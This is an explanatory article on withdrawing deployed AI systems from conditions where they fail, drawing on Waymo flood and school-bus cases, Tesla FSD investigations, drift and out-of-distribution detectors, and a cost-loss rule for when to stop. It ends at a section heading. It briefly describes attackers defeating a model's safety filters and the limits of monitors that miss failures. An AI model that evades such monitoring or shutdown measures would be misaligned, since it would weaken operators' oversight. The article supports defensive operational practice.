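# Withdrawing deployed AI systems from conditions where they are known to fail

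## What does it mean to withdraw an AI system from conditions it cannot handle?

On Sunday 22 November 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, announced that its driverless cars would stop carrying passengers across the San Francisco Bay Area at 4 a.m. the next day. It cited forecasts of severe storms, exceptionally high tides and official safety advisories (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). None of its cars had yet failed in that storm, but several had recently caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets, as Campbell (2026) reported on 18 November in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. Waymo suspended service that day when the storm was already under way (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026).

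Withdrawal means stopping or restricting a deployed AI system, either entirely or only in certain places, times, uses or conditions. Operators commonly need it when a system works well almost everywhere but fails in a few conditions they can name, such as water on the road for a robotaxi, a changed patient population for a hospital's prediction model, or a certain kind of request for a chatbot. Fixing the weakness may take weeks or months, but keeping the system away from the condition can take less than a day, and most of the service may continue in the meantime.

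### Design domains and known failures

Automated driving has the most exact vocabulary for this. Its central term is the operational design domain, or ODD. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, repeats the definition in SAE J3016, the engineering vocabulary of driving automation. An ODD is the set of "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system" or one of its features "is specifically designed to function". It can limit weather, geography, time of day, and which traffic and road features must be present or absent. A hypothetical ODD might cover city streets inside a mapped area, at any hour, at up to 45 miles per hour, with no standing water.

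Driverless robotaxis are Level 4 on the SAE scale. The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), describes that level in plain language as "Automated driving under defined conditions, with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". The document defines terms and is not a safety standard, so a company that follows it still has to decide which conditions to allow.

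Cars enforce some of these limits themselves. In its safety guidance, the University of York expects developers to show that a vehicle detects when the defined conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control back to a human driver. Withdrawal is a decision people make about a whole fleet, and it matters most where the car's own check is inadequate. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected that water on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit might be impassable, but it only slowed down and kept going, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

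A known failure condition is one in which the operator already has evidence that the system fails. A condition outside the operational design domain (ODD) isn't necessarily a known failure condition. A developer may leave out snow simply because nobody has tested the car in it. A condition can also be within the ODD until it causes trouble. Waymo responded on 20 April by narrowing what it called the "approved scope of operation", ruling out more situations in which a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road.

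An operator that has seen one kind of flood failure also has to judge how far the lesson applies to another. In April the concern was loss of control on fast roads, but in November the cars blocked city streets.

### From one type of road to full shutdown

Most withdrawals are partial. The narrowest kind, a scope restriction, bars the system from operating in some conditions and allows it to continue in the rest. Waymo's April flood restriction did this through weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. The company also restricted freeway driving after its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in six events that month, as it reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

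An operator can combine narrow and broad measures. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* that on 21 May Waymo stopped using freeways anywhere in the United States and paused its entire Atlanta service, with Dallas and Houston also on hold because of severe weather. Passengers in Phoenix lost only the fast route across town, while those in Atlanta could not ride at all.

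Operators of software services more often disable a function than withdraw the service from a place. In February 2024, for example, Google paused its Gemini chatbot's generation of images of people (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). An operator can also keep every function but limit how much people can use the service or who can use it, as OpenAI did when it blocked access from all of Italy (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023, *Deployment corrections*). If an update introduced the fault, it makes sense to roll back to an earlier version.

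Full shutdown is the most complete form of withdrawal. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta took down its language model Galactica, which made things up, after three days. This ordering is based on how much of the service remains overall, but a partial withdrawal can still be a full shutdown for some users, as the Italian block was for users in Rome.

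The argument for narrow measures is that people depend on deployed models. O'Brien and colleagues argue that shutting a model down is more likely than a targeted limit to break the products customers have built on it, and that in some industries the interruption could lead to deaths. Tay and Galactica were easy to withdraw partly because they were so new that few people relied on them.

Narrow restrictions can fail to contain the problem, however. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company is failing to stop attacks on its model's safety filters. It considers keeping the model available to vetted customers, but shuts off access for everyone because the attackers could hijack the vetted accounts. A restriction is useful only if the operator can enforce it. A robotaxi operator, for example, needs forecasts and maps good enough to show where the water will be.

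### An early framework for language models

O'Brien and colleagues wrote in September 2023 that very little public work dealt with what developers should do after deployment. They focused on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and on catastrophes such as a model helping someone design a pathogen. They call a restriction on a deployed model a "deployment correction" and sort the options into five categories. The last column below adds a rough robotaxi counterpart, which is not in their paper.

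| Category | Some of the options | Robotaxi counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Block certain users; admit only a vetted list | Carry employees only |
| Access frequency limits | Cap prompts, calls, users or applications | Put fewer cars on the road |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filter outputs; limit how much text the model can process at once; limit autonomy | No freeway driving |
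| Use case restrictions | Prohibit high-stakes applications; cut off tools such as web browsing | No airport trips |
| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market; cut power; destroy it; bar redeployment until an independent review | No service in any city |

This scheme covers who uses a model, how heavily, with which abilities and for what purpose. It has no obvious place for external conditions such as a flooded street. This omission is reasonable for a model that answers prompts from a data centre but serious for a car. The scheme does not list rollback separately either. The paper includes it among the fallbacks for a system that has stopped. Customers might return to an older model, ordinary software or human operators.

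The process for using these tools has four stages, which the paper adapts from cybersecurity: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. Preparation means identifying possible threats, setting triggers (the signals that start a withdrawal), deciding who may act, and arranging fallbacks.

Another invented scenario illustrates the stages. Company A raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour, which turns out to make autonomous agents built on its model practical. Journalists then discover that political operatives are using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company's security team learns of this from the press, which counts as monitoring, and escalates it to the chief security officer. The company already has a plan for this type of misuse. In the execution stage, it restores the hourly limit for everyone except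 a pre-approved list of safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, and informs customers and government agencies. During several months of follow-up, the company identifies the culprits and adds tracking before lifting the limit.

The framework rests on invented scenarios and on practice from older fields such as cybersecurity and nuclear power, so it is best read as an early proposal. Newer work has mostly added official backing and firmer triggers. Zhang and colleagues describe guidelines for generative AI emergencies that a Chinese national standards committee issued in September 2025, with almost the same four stages, ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

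They also describe frontier safety policies, which commit a developer in advance to specific safeguards if a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish and follow such a policy, and to report any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours. New York's version, with a 72-hour reporting limit, takes effect in January 2027. Zhang and colleagues extend access restrictions to the developer's own staff, since a dangerous model can also do harm inside the company.

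Most of this bears on planning, testing and reporting. Stopping a system still depends heavily on the developer's own resolve, and voluntary promises can change. Zhang and colleagues note that in February 2026 Anthropic, citing collective action problems, dropped a commitment to pause the development of models if its safety measures were inadequate, though that commitment did not concern deployed systems.

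### Repair, retirement, non-release and recall

Withdrawing an AI system means keeping it out of the conditions where it fails while leaving the underlying weakness in place, whereas repair changes the system so that it no longer fails. Waymo used repair alone when its cars had trouble with school buses. After a software release in August 2025, some cars stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its lights were still flashing. Engineers identified the behaviour in October, and Waymo sent a correction to all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November.

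The chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) includes no restriction on where or when the cars drove in the meantime. No collisions occurred, but Waymo knew of 12 citations for passing school buses, dated between 25 September and 14 November. So some cars were still doing this after the engineers had understood why. A withdrawal, say from streets near schools at the start and end of the school day, would have covered that period, though it would have reduced service.

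Unlike withdrawal, permanent retirement involves no plan to bring the system back. The two can be hard to distinguish because a pause may quietly become permanent, and O'Brien and colleagues place destroying a model under the same heading as temporarily removing it. A decision not to release a system comes earlier than either. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, according to Zhang and colleagues, twenty companies promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. No user depends on an unreleased system yet, so nobody needs a fallback.

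"Recall" is the most misleading of the related terms. In US vehicle law, a recall is a manufacturer's formal notice and remedy of a safety defect, and it need not take any vehicle off the road. If the defect is in software, the manufacturer can send the remedy over the air. Electrek's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis over flooded road incident, deploying OTA software fix* (2026) gave as its key point about the flood recall that no car had to visit a service centre. Waymo also owned every affected car, so it had no other owners to notify.

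A company can decide on a recall before or after it fixes the fault. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the school bus recall on 2 December 2025, fifteen days after the last car had received the correction. In the flood case, the company restricted its cars on 20 April, decided on a recall on 24 April and filed the report on 6 May. It was still developing the final remedy when NHTSA (2026) acknowledged that filing. The flood recall thus included a withdrawal, as an interim measure, while the school bus recall did not. A headline about 3,791 recalled robotaxis doesn't show how many cars stopped or when anything changed.

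### Three delays

The time a withdrawal takes has three parts. The detection delay runs from the first failure until it is recognized. The decision delay runs from recognition to the decision to restrict or halt the system. The execution delay runs from that decision until the system has stopped.

| Time | Event | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | A robotaxi stalls in a flooded underpass | |
| 14:25 | Staff recognise that flooding is the cause | Detection: 25 minutes |
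| 14:40 | The duty manager decides to stop service in the district | Decision: 15 minutes |
| 15:10 | The last car in the district has parked | Execution: 30 minutes |

The total is 70 minutes. If cars kept stalling at a steady six an hour, about seven more would stall in that time, and saving ten minutes at any point would prevent one of those stalls. In practice the rate would fall towards the end, as cars parked. An operator should therefore work on whichever delay is longest. If a company takes an hour to find someone with the authority to use the off switch, making the switch faster will help little.

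Real cases are harder to time, because the first failure is often recognized only in hindsight. Waymo detected through its monitoring that a car had moved off too early beside a school bus on 22 September 2025, but learned only later that this was the first known event of its kind. Before the storm of 23 November 2026, Waymo acted on a forecast and stopped without waiting for a failure, so there was no detection delay to measure. Passengers had some notice, because Waymo announced the stop on Sunday, hours before it took effect at 4 a.m. on Monday.

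### Who can still reach the system

A decision to stop an AI system takes effect only if the people who make it still have access to the running system. Waymo has that access because it owns the cars and supplies their maps and software. A developer also has it when it runs a model on computers it controls and customers use the model through an online interface. O'Brien and colleagues limit their proposal to models deployed this way and call the same restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open-source models.

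A model is hard to withdraw once people have downloaded its weights, the trained numbers that make it up. The developer can take down the download page or publish a safer version, but existing copies keep working on other people's machines. The same is true when secret weights leak.

Once a model's weights have been downloaded, control passes to whoever runs each copy. A hospital that has installed an open-weight model can switch off its own installation as readily as any other software. Governments can also act on the organisations that run the copies. Zhang and colleagues report that in early 2026 Chinese regulators restricted the use of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. Companies that rent out computing power can cut off a customer's machines, but they cannot stop a copy running on hardware the user owns. No single decision can withdraw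 every copy, and a user who wants to keep running the model in the condition where it fails can do so.

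## What signals tell an operator to withdraw?

Waymo's first November pause in San Francisco came after cars got stuck in flooded streets, and its second was based on a forecast alone. Triggers come from conditions outside the system, the system's own sensing, measurements of its performance, and reports from users, police, schools or journalists. They tend to arrive in roughly that order, and the early ones are usually weaker evidence. A forecast of heavy rain tomorrow gives an operator a day to prepare but doesn't prove that any car will stall, and an operator that waits for proof will already have a stalled car blocking the road.

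### Outside conditions

An operator can monitor some conditions without looking at the AI system, using weather forecasts, official flood warnings, road-closure data and school calendars. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with aircraft that use cameras to land, distinguishes two ways of monitoring an operational design domain (ODD). One checks variables such as the state of the vehicle and its environment against the design requirements. The other describes the range of data the model can handle. Only environmental variables are of much use in advance, because a fleet manager can look up tomorrow's rainfall forecast before the cameras have recorded any images.

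The limits of a system's operational design domain (ODD) don't always match the limits of its training data. Light rain may be well inside a robotaxi's ODD, yet low sun on a wet road could still produce images unlike anything in the training data.

How much notice an operator gets depends on the source. A school calendar gives months, a planned road closure perhaps days, and a storm forecast hours or days. Official warnings may give only minutes, and flooding sometimes starts before they are issued. Each source can also be wrong. A forecast that is right for the city can be wrong for a particular street, a road crew can start early, and a school can change its hours.

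In a false alarm of this kind, the operator loses a morning's service. The more serious limitation is that operators can use outside conditions as a signal only for weaknesses they already know about. A forecast of fog is a reason to withdraw a system only if there is evidence that the system fails in fog.

### The system's own sensing

A car on the road can detect conditions that no forecast contains. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) uses the example of automated trucks driving between depots and treats leaving the ODD as inevitable on open roads. When that happens, the truck must correctly measure the relevant conditions, recognise that they put it outside its limits, and carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as stopping at the roadside. Waymo's car on the flooded road in April failed at the last step.

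*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitors designed to detect when a vehicle is approaching a limit and reduce what it does before its performance becomes unsafe.

If a car leaves its operational design domain without detecting it, it may go on driving normally for some time. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out that if something then breaks, the car may no longer be able to stop safely, so the outcome "could be a matter of luck". Near a boundary, such as the edge of a fog bank, a car may also cross in and out many times without detecting it.

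This trigger comes within seconds of the condition, and sometimes just before it. A fleet operator can also use it as a warning about other cars. If several vehicles report fog on the same bridge, the operator can close the bridge to the rest of the fleet.

### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) shows how self-monitoring can fail. FSD is a driver assistance system, so a human must supervise it and take over when it fails. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began moving away from radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when something like glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and warn the driver in time to respond.

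NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closes the first stage of an investigation that the agency opened in October 2024 after four crashes. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes investigators reviewed, Tesla's FSD software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

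Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, seven months after a fatal crash and one day after reporting that crash to NHTSA. According to its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars. Tesla also told investigators that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which led NHTSA to suspect under-reporting.

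On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Just Auto describes as a required step before the agency can pursue a recall. In the opening summary, NHTSA extends its concern to the updated detector. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and includes six more incidents that may be related.

The questions NHTSA sent Tesla on 2 July, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), are a good guide to what anyone would need to know about such a detector. The agency asked for counts of correct alerts, misses and false alarms. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction once it comes into view, and how long after that it takes to decide whether to disengage and to alert the driver. These are the same detection, decision and execution delays, measured in seconds within one car.

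A 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, which raises the question of whether drivers will notice it. Even a correct detection does little good if the driver misses the alert.

Reducing misses tends to increase false alarms. A detector that reacts to every patch of glare will slow the car needlessly, and drivers will learn to ignore it. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA asked what the company had changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had made the system miss more. The same day, the agency closed a separate 2022 investigation of unexpected deceleration in 695,000 Teslas. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency cited a low demonstrated hazard. That contrast suggests missed detections deserve more weight here, though too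 much needless braking is also dangerous.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those about alerts and false braking. No recall or closure had become public by 5 December 2026.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Tesla's detector is built to detect a particular kind of problem. Out-of-distribution detection is more general and tries to flag any input unlike the model's training data. It could in principle catch problems that nobody listed, including some inside the ODD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a traffic sign so rare in the training images that the model never learned it.

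Many of these detectors use either the model's confidence or its features, the internal numbers it computes to represent an input. A confidence-based detector might flag an input when the model's most likely answer has a probability below some threshold. A feature-based detector flags an input whose features are far from those of the training examples.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that both can go badly wrong. They examined 14 image classifiers and set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed as familiar. On average, the confidence-based methods also let through over 60% of the unfamiliar images. For a language model tested on two unfamiliar sets of text, the figure was above 90%.

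Their explanation is that training doesn't require a classifier to learn the features that would identify an unfamiliar kind of input. A model trained to separate cats from dogs learns only the features that distinguish them, so it may confidently label an aeroplane that happens to have some of those features. The opposite error also occurs, because the model can be unsure how to label an ordinary photograph that contains two objects.

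The problem shrinks slowly as models get larger. Developers can also add an "anything else" category to the training, but Li and colleagues found that this worked only when the examples in it resembled the model's later inputs. A robotaxi operator could therefore train a detector for flooded streets with some hope of success, but training one for hazards nobody has anticipated is much harder.

### Declining a single case

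A system that detects it is in difficulty does not have to stop altogether. It can abstain, which means declining one case, or passing it to a human, and carrying on with the next. A hospital model might leave an unusual scan to a radiologist, and a robotaxi might have a remote worker judge whether a lane is open.

A system that abstains declines a case within moments, and its permitted scope stays the same. Withdrawal is a decision by people to remove a whole set of cases from that scope, including those the system would have handled well. Abstention is far less disruptive when it works, but it depends on the system detecting when it is likely to fail. If the model classifies most unfamiliar inputs as familiar, it will answer most of them. Withdrawal doesn't depend on the system's detection, so an operator can keep cars off a flooded road whether or not the cars can detect water.

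Abstention also requires enough people to answer the cars' questions. Suppose 20 remote workers take two minutes per question and can together answer 600 an hour. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 asks once every four hours, the workers get 250 questions an hour. If a storm raises the rate to four questions per car per hour, they get 4,000, most of the cars wait in the road, and the operator has to withdraw the fleet.

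Remote help can fail in other ways. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) notes that driving a car remotely requires a stable network connection, which may limit it to disconnected areas. Remote workers also make mistakes, as one in Austin did when responding to a query from a Waymo car about a school bus.

### Drift statistics

Drift monitors look at many inputs together. They compare a recent window of inputs, or of the model's outputs, with a reference set from a period when the model worked well. A common measure in finance is the population stability index, or PSI. It sorts cases into bins and adds up

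$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of reference cases in bin $i$ and $q_i$ is the share of recent ones. If half of a lender's applicants used to be under 40 and now 72% are, the PSI is about 0.21. Many firms treat anything above 0.2 as a significant shift, a convention that Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, criticises for having no theoretical basis.

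A significant shift may still be harmless. A younger set of applicants, for example, may be just as easy to assess. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports a similar case in fraud data, where the inputs shifted but a classifier's performance did not drop significantly in any later period.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) measured how often detectors make each kind of error. It compared 15 standard detectors with a new one, CALD, on 14 datasets, using models that predict from tables of data. A shift counted as harmful if it cut accuracy by more than about 4.8 percentage points, so seven datasets had harmful shifts and seven had harmless ones. Every detector looked at batches of 128 cases, with its threshold set to give 5% false alarms when nothing had changed.

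CALD briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on the new batch while staying correct on a set of familiar, labelled cases. If the new cases are familiar too, these aims conflict. If the model can do both easily, the new batch probably comes from somewhere else. Averaging the published results over the datasets gives these error rates for CALD and three of the standard detectors:

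| Detector | What it uses | Harmful shifts missed | Harmless shifts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | Difference between two sets of inputs | 6% | 83% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the training data | 35% | 39% |
| Maximum softmax probability | The model's confidence | 5% | 55% |
| CALD, on the TabICL model | How easily the model can contradict itself | 5% | 43% |

None of these is good enough to stop a service automatically. MMD misses little because it raises an alarm at almost everything. CALD does better, but it only modestly outperforms simple confidence, and on a second model, TabPFN, it missed 23% of harmful shifts. The researchers also chose one of its settings for each dataset using examples of the shift it had to detect, and an operator wouldn't have those examples. They report similar average detection with a fixed setting.

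On one dataset of income records, the model's accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift, but 12 of the 15 standard detectors still flagged nearly every batch.

Nguyen and colleagues give a reason no monitor of this sort can be perfect. Accuracy falls only if more cases land in the region where the model makes mistakes. A monitor without the correct answers can't locate that region, so it reacts to any shift in the cases, whether or not accuracy falls.

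Confidence does much better in this table than in the image tests by Li and colleagues. The tasks differ, but pooling probably helps, since a slight loss of confidence is much more informative across 128 cases than in a single case. In tests on satellite images, *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that larger windows generally detected more shifts, but they also take longer to fill. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) adds that the choice of window affects what counts as drift, and that real data rarely include a record of when drift occurred.

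Results can look much better when the shift is known and its starting point is clear. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested monitors on models that screen text for harmful content, in 800 combinations of model and conditions. An alarm eventually sounded in all 800, but in 106 it sounded before the shift began or also sounded on a comparison stream with no shift. The average delay was about 40 to 46 steps, depending on the window.

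Drift statistics therefore make a reasonable prompt for a person to investigate. They are weak grounds for withdrawal by themselves, unless stopping is cheap.

### Measured performance

Error rates, near misses and human overrides are more direct evidence because they show what the system did. A robotaxi operator can see a stalled car or a sudden swerve within minutes. But something has to go wrong first, and rare conditions produce few events to count. If a fleet has made 300 trips in fog without a crash, the true crash rate in fog could still be as high as one in 100 trips, at the 95% confidence level.

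Performance can also fall while every input looks normal, because the link between the inputs and the outcome has changed. Suppose a lender uses a model to approve 700 applicants a month, and the model predicts that 5% of them, or 35, will default. Then a large local employer closes. Applications filed before the layoffs look the same as earlier ones, but 10% of the approved applicants, or 70, will now default.

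*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) uses the term real drift for a change in the link between inputs and correct answers, $P(y \mid x)$, while the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, stays the same. It calls the reverse case virtual drift. Under real drift, any statistic that an operator computes from the inputs and the model's answers behaves exactly as before, so no monitor of those data alone can detect the change.

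Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, confirmed this by artificially altering a dataset of 1.37 million loans. When only the outcomes changed, none of the monitoring measures changed, because none of them used outcomes. The experiment is a useful check on the logic, but it doesn't show how often such drift happens. It is likely in fraud detection, because criminals try to make their transactions look legitimate.

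Detecting real drift requires labels, here the true outcomes, which often arrive late. Solozobov puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud, during which customers dispute charges and banks investigate, and at 12 to 36 months for consumer loans. In medicine it can be months or years. If the lender's model started failing in January, its error rate might not show the failure until the following January or later.

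Before final outcomes are known, operators can track substitutes such as missed first payments or the number of cases staff send for manual review. They can also estimate accuracy from the model's stated confidence. But that estimate is reliable only if the confidence figures are still right, and Solozobov notes that it is usually too high after real drift, when the operator most needs a warning.

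Human overrides have a similar flaw because they measure how often a person noticed a problem. NHTSA believes that the drivers in the nine Tesla crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD. A driver who doesn't know that won't take over, so the record would show few overrides in the conditions where the system was weakest.

According to a letter from Senator Markey's office, a Tesla sends nothing to the company's automated reporting system after a crash severe enough to disable its communications. An operator that counts only the crashes its vehicles report will tend to miss the most serious ones, so it should treat a car that suddenly stops transmitting as a possible crash.

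### Reports from outside

People outside the company can notice failures that it doesn't measure. They often report these late, after several incidents, but their complaints may still be the first signal the company gets. OpenAI received such complaints from users about GPT-4o in 2025.

Complaints helped drive another investigation of FSD. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) describes its subject as manoeuvres that may break traffic laws. The agency had 58 reported incidents in October 2025. By early December it knew of 62 complaints, four media reports and 14 reports from Tesla, according to Asianet Newsable. Neowin's *Regulators investigate Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' for traffic rule violations* reported that NHTSA, working with the Maryland authorities, found that several incidents had happened at the same intersection in Joppa. The totals don't show this pattern, but an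 operator who knew about it could have barred the system from that intersection alone.

By contrast, NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no consumer complaints behind the reduced-visibility investigation. Those cases came from crash reports and the media. A plausible reason is that people in the car can see it run a red light but can't see that its cameras are dazzled. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence of safety when users can't see the failure.

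Outsiders also lack the data to establish what happened. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes an effort to identify such crashes from partly redacted federal records. A report may be mistaken, or several reports may describe the same event.

A small amount of evidence can start an inquiry. On 23 September 2026 NHTSA received a petition, with three links to video, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that the agency opened a review of about 1,000 vehicles on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition. An operator should be able to check such a claim much faster than a regulator can, by comparing its cars' recorded speeds and positions with when and where the school-zone limits apply.

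## How should the threshold for withdrawing be set?

An operator that sees a 30% chance of flooding in the forecast can make two mistakes. It can stop the service and find that the streets stay dry, or keep going and have cars stall in the water. The right threshold depends on how much harm each mistake does.

### Weighing the harm of running against the cost of stopping

A simple rule needs only three quantities, all measured per hour of service in the same unit. Let $a$ be the extra harm from running the system instead of its substitute while the bad condition holds. Let $b$ be the harm that running it avoids in normal conditions, and let $K$ be the value of the service lost when it is withdrawn. Human drivers are the main substitute for a robotaxi, so $b$ is positive if the robotaxi drives more safely than they do on a dry road.

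If the bad condition has probability $p$, running the system adds an expected harm of $pa$ and avoids $(1-p)b$. Stopping removes both but costs $K$. The operator should therefore withdraw when

$$pa - (1-p)b > K, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{K+b}{a+b}$$

With the invented values $a = 50$, $b = 1$ and $K = 4$, the threshold is 5/51, or about 10%. At a 20% chance of flooding, running the cars does an expected net harm of 10 − 0.8 = 9.2 per hour, which is more than the harm of 4 from stopping them. At 5%, the net harm is only about 1.6, so the cars should stay on the road.

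If $b$ is zero, the threshold becomes $K/a$, which weather forecasters call the cost-loss ratio. *GenCast* (2023), which describes an AI weather model, credits the idea to Thompson in 1952. The $b$ term matters when the system is safer than its substitute in ordinary weather, because stopping it needlessly then puts people at risk as well as losing fares.

| Case | $a$ | $b$ | $K$ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
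| Starting values | 50 | 1 | 4 | 9.8% |
| Twice the harm in a flood | 100 | 1 | 4 | 5.0% |
| Ten times the harm in a flood | 500 | 1 | 4 | 1.0% |
| Lost service costs twice as much | 50 | 1 | 8 | 17.6% |
| Lost service costs nothing | 50 | 1 | 0 | 2.0% |
| System much safer than its substitute on dry roads | 50 | 5 | 4 | 16.4% |
| System slightly worse than its substitute on dry roads | 50 | −2 | 4 | 4.2% |

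The threshold is roughly inversely proportional to $a$, which is usually the hardest of the three to estimate. If $K$ is larger than $a$, the threshold exceeds 100% and the operator should keep the system running even when a flood is certain. If the system is so much worse than its substitute on dry roads that $b$ is below $-K$, it shouldn't run in any weather.

The rule also favours narrow restrictions. Suppose nearly all the flood harm would happen in one low-lying district that has a tenth of the service. For that district, $a$ is still about 50, but $K$ is 0.4 and $b$ is 0.1, so the threshold drops to 1%. The operator should close the district on a slight risk of flooding. If it can keep the cars out of the district, it may never need to close the rest of the city.

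All this assumes that events forecast at 10% happen 10% of the time. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) calls this taking the forecast at face value. An operator can check the assumption against past forecasts. If floods followed 20% of the forecasts that gave a 10% chance, the stated probabilities are too low and the operator should act at a lower stated probability.

Staff on duty may find it easier to work with measured limits, such as millimetres of rain per hour. *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Against Operator-Conditioned Weather Hazards* (2026), a paper on aircraft, uses limits that each operator sets for temperature, visibility, rain and wind at advisory, caution and warning levels. It stresses that operators need to identify places where conditions breach several limits at once, such as high wind with low visibility. A robotaxi company could send out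 fewer cars at the advisory level, keep them off low-lying roads at the caution level, and stop service at the warning level.

### Leaving time to clear the roads

A correct alarm is of little use if it comes too late to get the cars off the road. It has to leave enough time both to decide on the withdrawal and to carry it out. If flooding is forecast for 17:00, the last car needs an hour to finish its trip and park, and the duty manager needs 15 minutes to decide, then the alarm must come by 15:45.

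*A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025) includes this constraint in a rule for sending out de-icing crews. A dispatch counts as effective only if the crew leaves early enough to arrive before the ice. In its illustrative example, a dispatch costs $50,000 and the avoidable loss is $400,000, so the threshold is 12.5% if the crew prevents the entire loss.

Stopping still helps if the alarm is late. With 40 minutes' warning instead of 60, and cars parking at a steady rate, a third of the fleet is still out when the water arrives, and the last car parks 20 minutes later. At $a = 50$ per hour for the full fleet, the expected harm in a flood is about 3 units, compared with 50 for every hour the fleet runs normally.

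An early forecast above the threshold isn't always a reason to stop at once. If the forecast at 13:00 gives a 15% chance of flooding, the operator can wait for the 15:45 forecast, which may give 3% or 40%, and still have time to clear the roads. Waiting is a mistake only if it makes the stop more expensive or less complete. *Learning forecasts of rare stratospheric transitions from short simulations* (2021) similarly argues that an alarm threshold for extreme weather should depend on both probability and lead time. It gives the example of snow in Minnesota next winter, which anyone can predict with certainty in June.

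A fleet that can get off the roads quickly can wait for a later forecast, which is usually more accurate. A fleet that needs six hours has to rely on something like *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which predicts extreme rain two to six hours ahead. In its tests of economic value, the system generates four forecasts and uses the share that exceed a rainfall limit as the probability of heavy rain. That share can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, which is too coarse for a threshold of 10%. If the true probability is 10% and the four forecasts are independent, there is about a 66% chance that none of them will exceed the limit.

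### What a false alarm costs

With a threshold near 10%, most withdrawals on borderline forecasts will turn out to be unnecessary. When the forecast chance of flooding is exactly 10%, the streets will stay dry nine times in ten. In the worked example, it's worth accepting about nine hours of needless stops to avoid one hour of running through a flood, because a needless stop costs $K + b = 5$ per hour, while running through a flood costs $a - K = 46$ more per hour than stopping would have.

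Stopping also causes some harm regardless of how long the withdrawal lasts. Passengers have to change their plans, and *Automated vehicles* (2026) warns that a stopped vehicle can itself be in an unacceptably dangerous position. Suppose this harm is 10 units per stop. Spread over a five-hour withdrawal, it adds 2 to $K$ and raises the threshold from 10% to 14%. Over a one-hour withdrawal, it adds 10 and raises the threshold to 29%. Short withdrawals therefore need stronger evidence, unless the operator can reduce the harm from stopping.

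The formula leaves out some possible effects of repeated false alarms. Staff who have seen many of them may hesitate over the next alarm, and passengers may stop relying on the service. An operator can allow for this by raising $K$, but it should first have evidence of these effects, because it will also be tempted to set the threshold higher to avoid losing revenue.

### Alarms from failure counts

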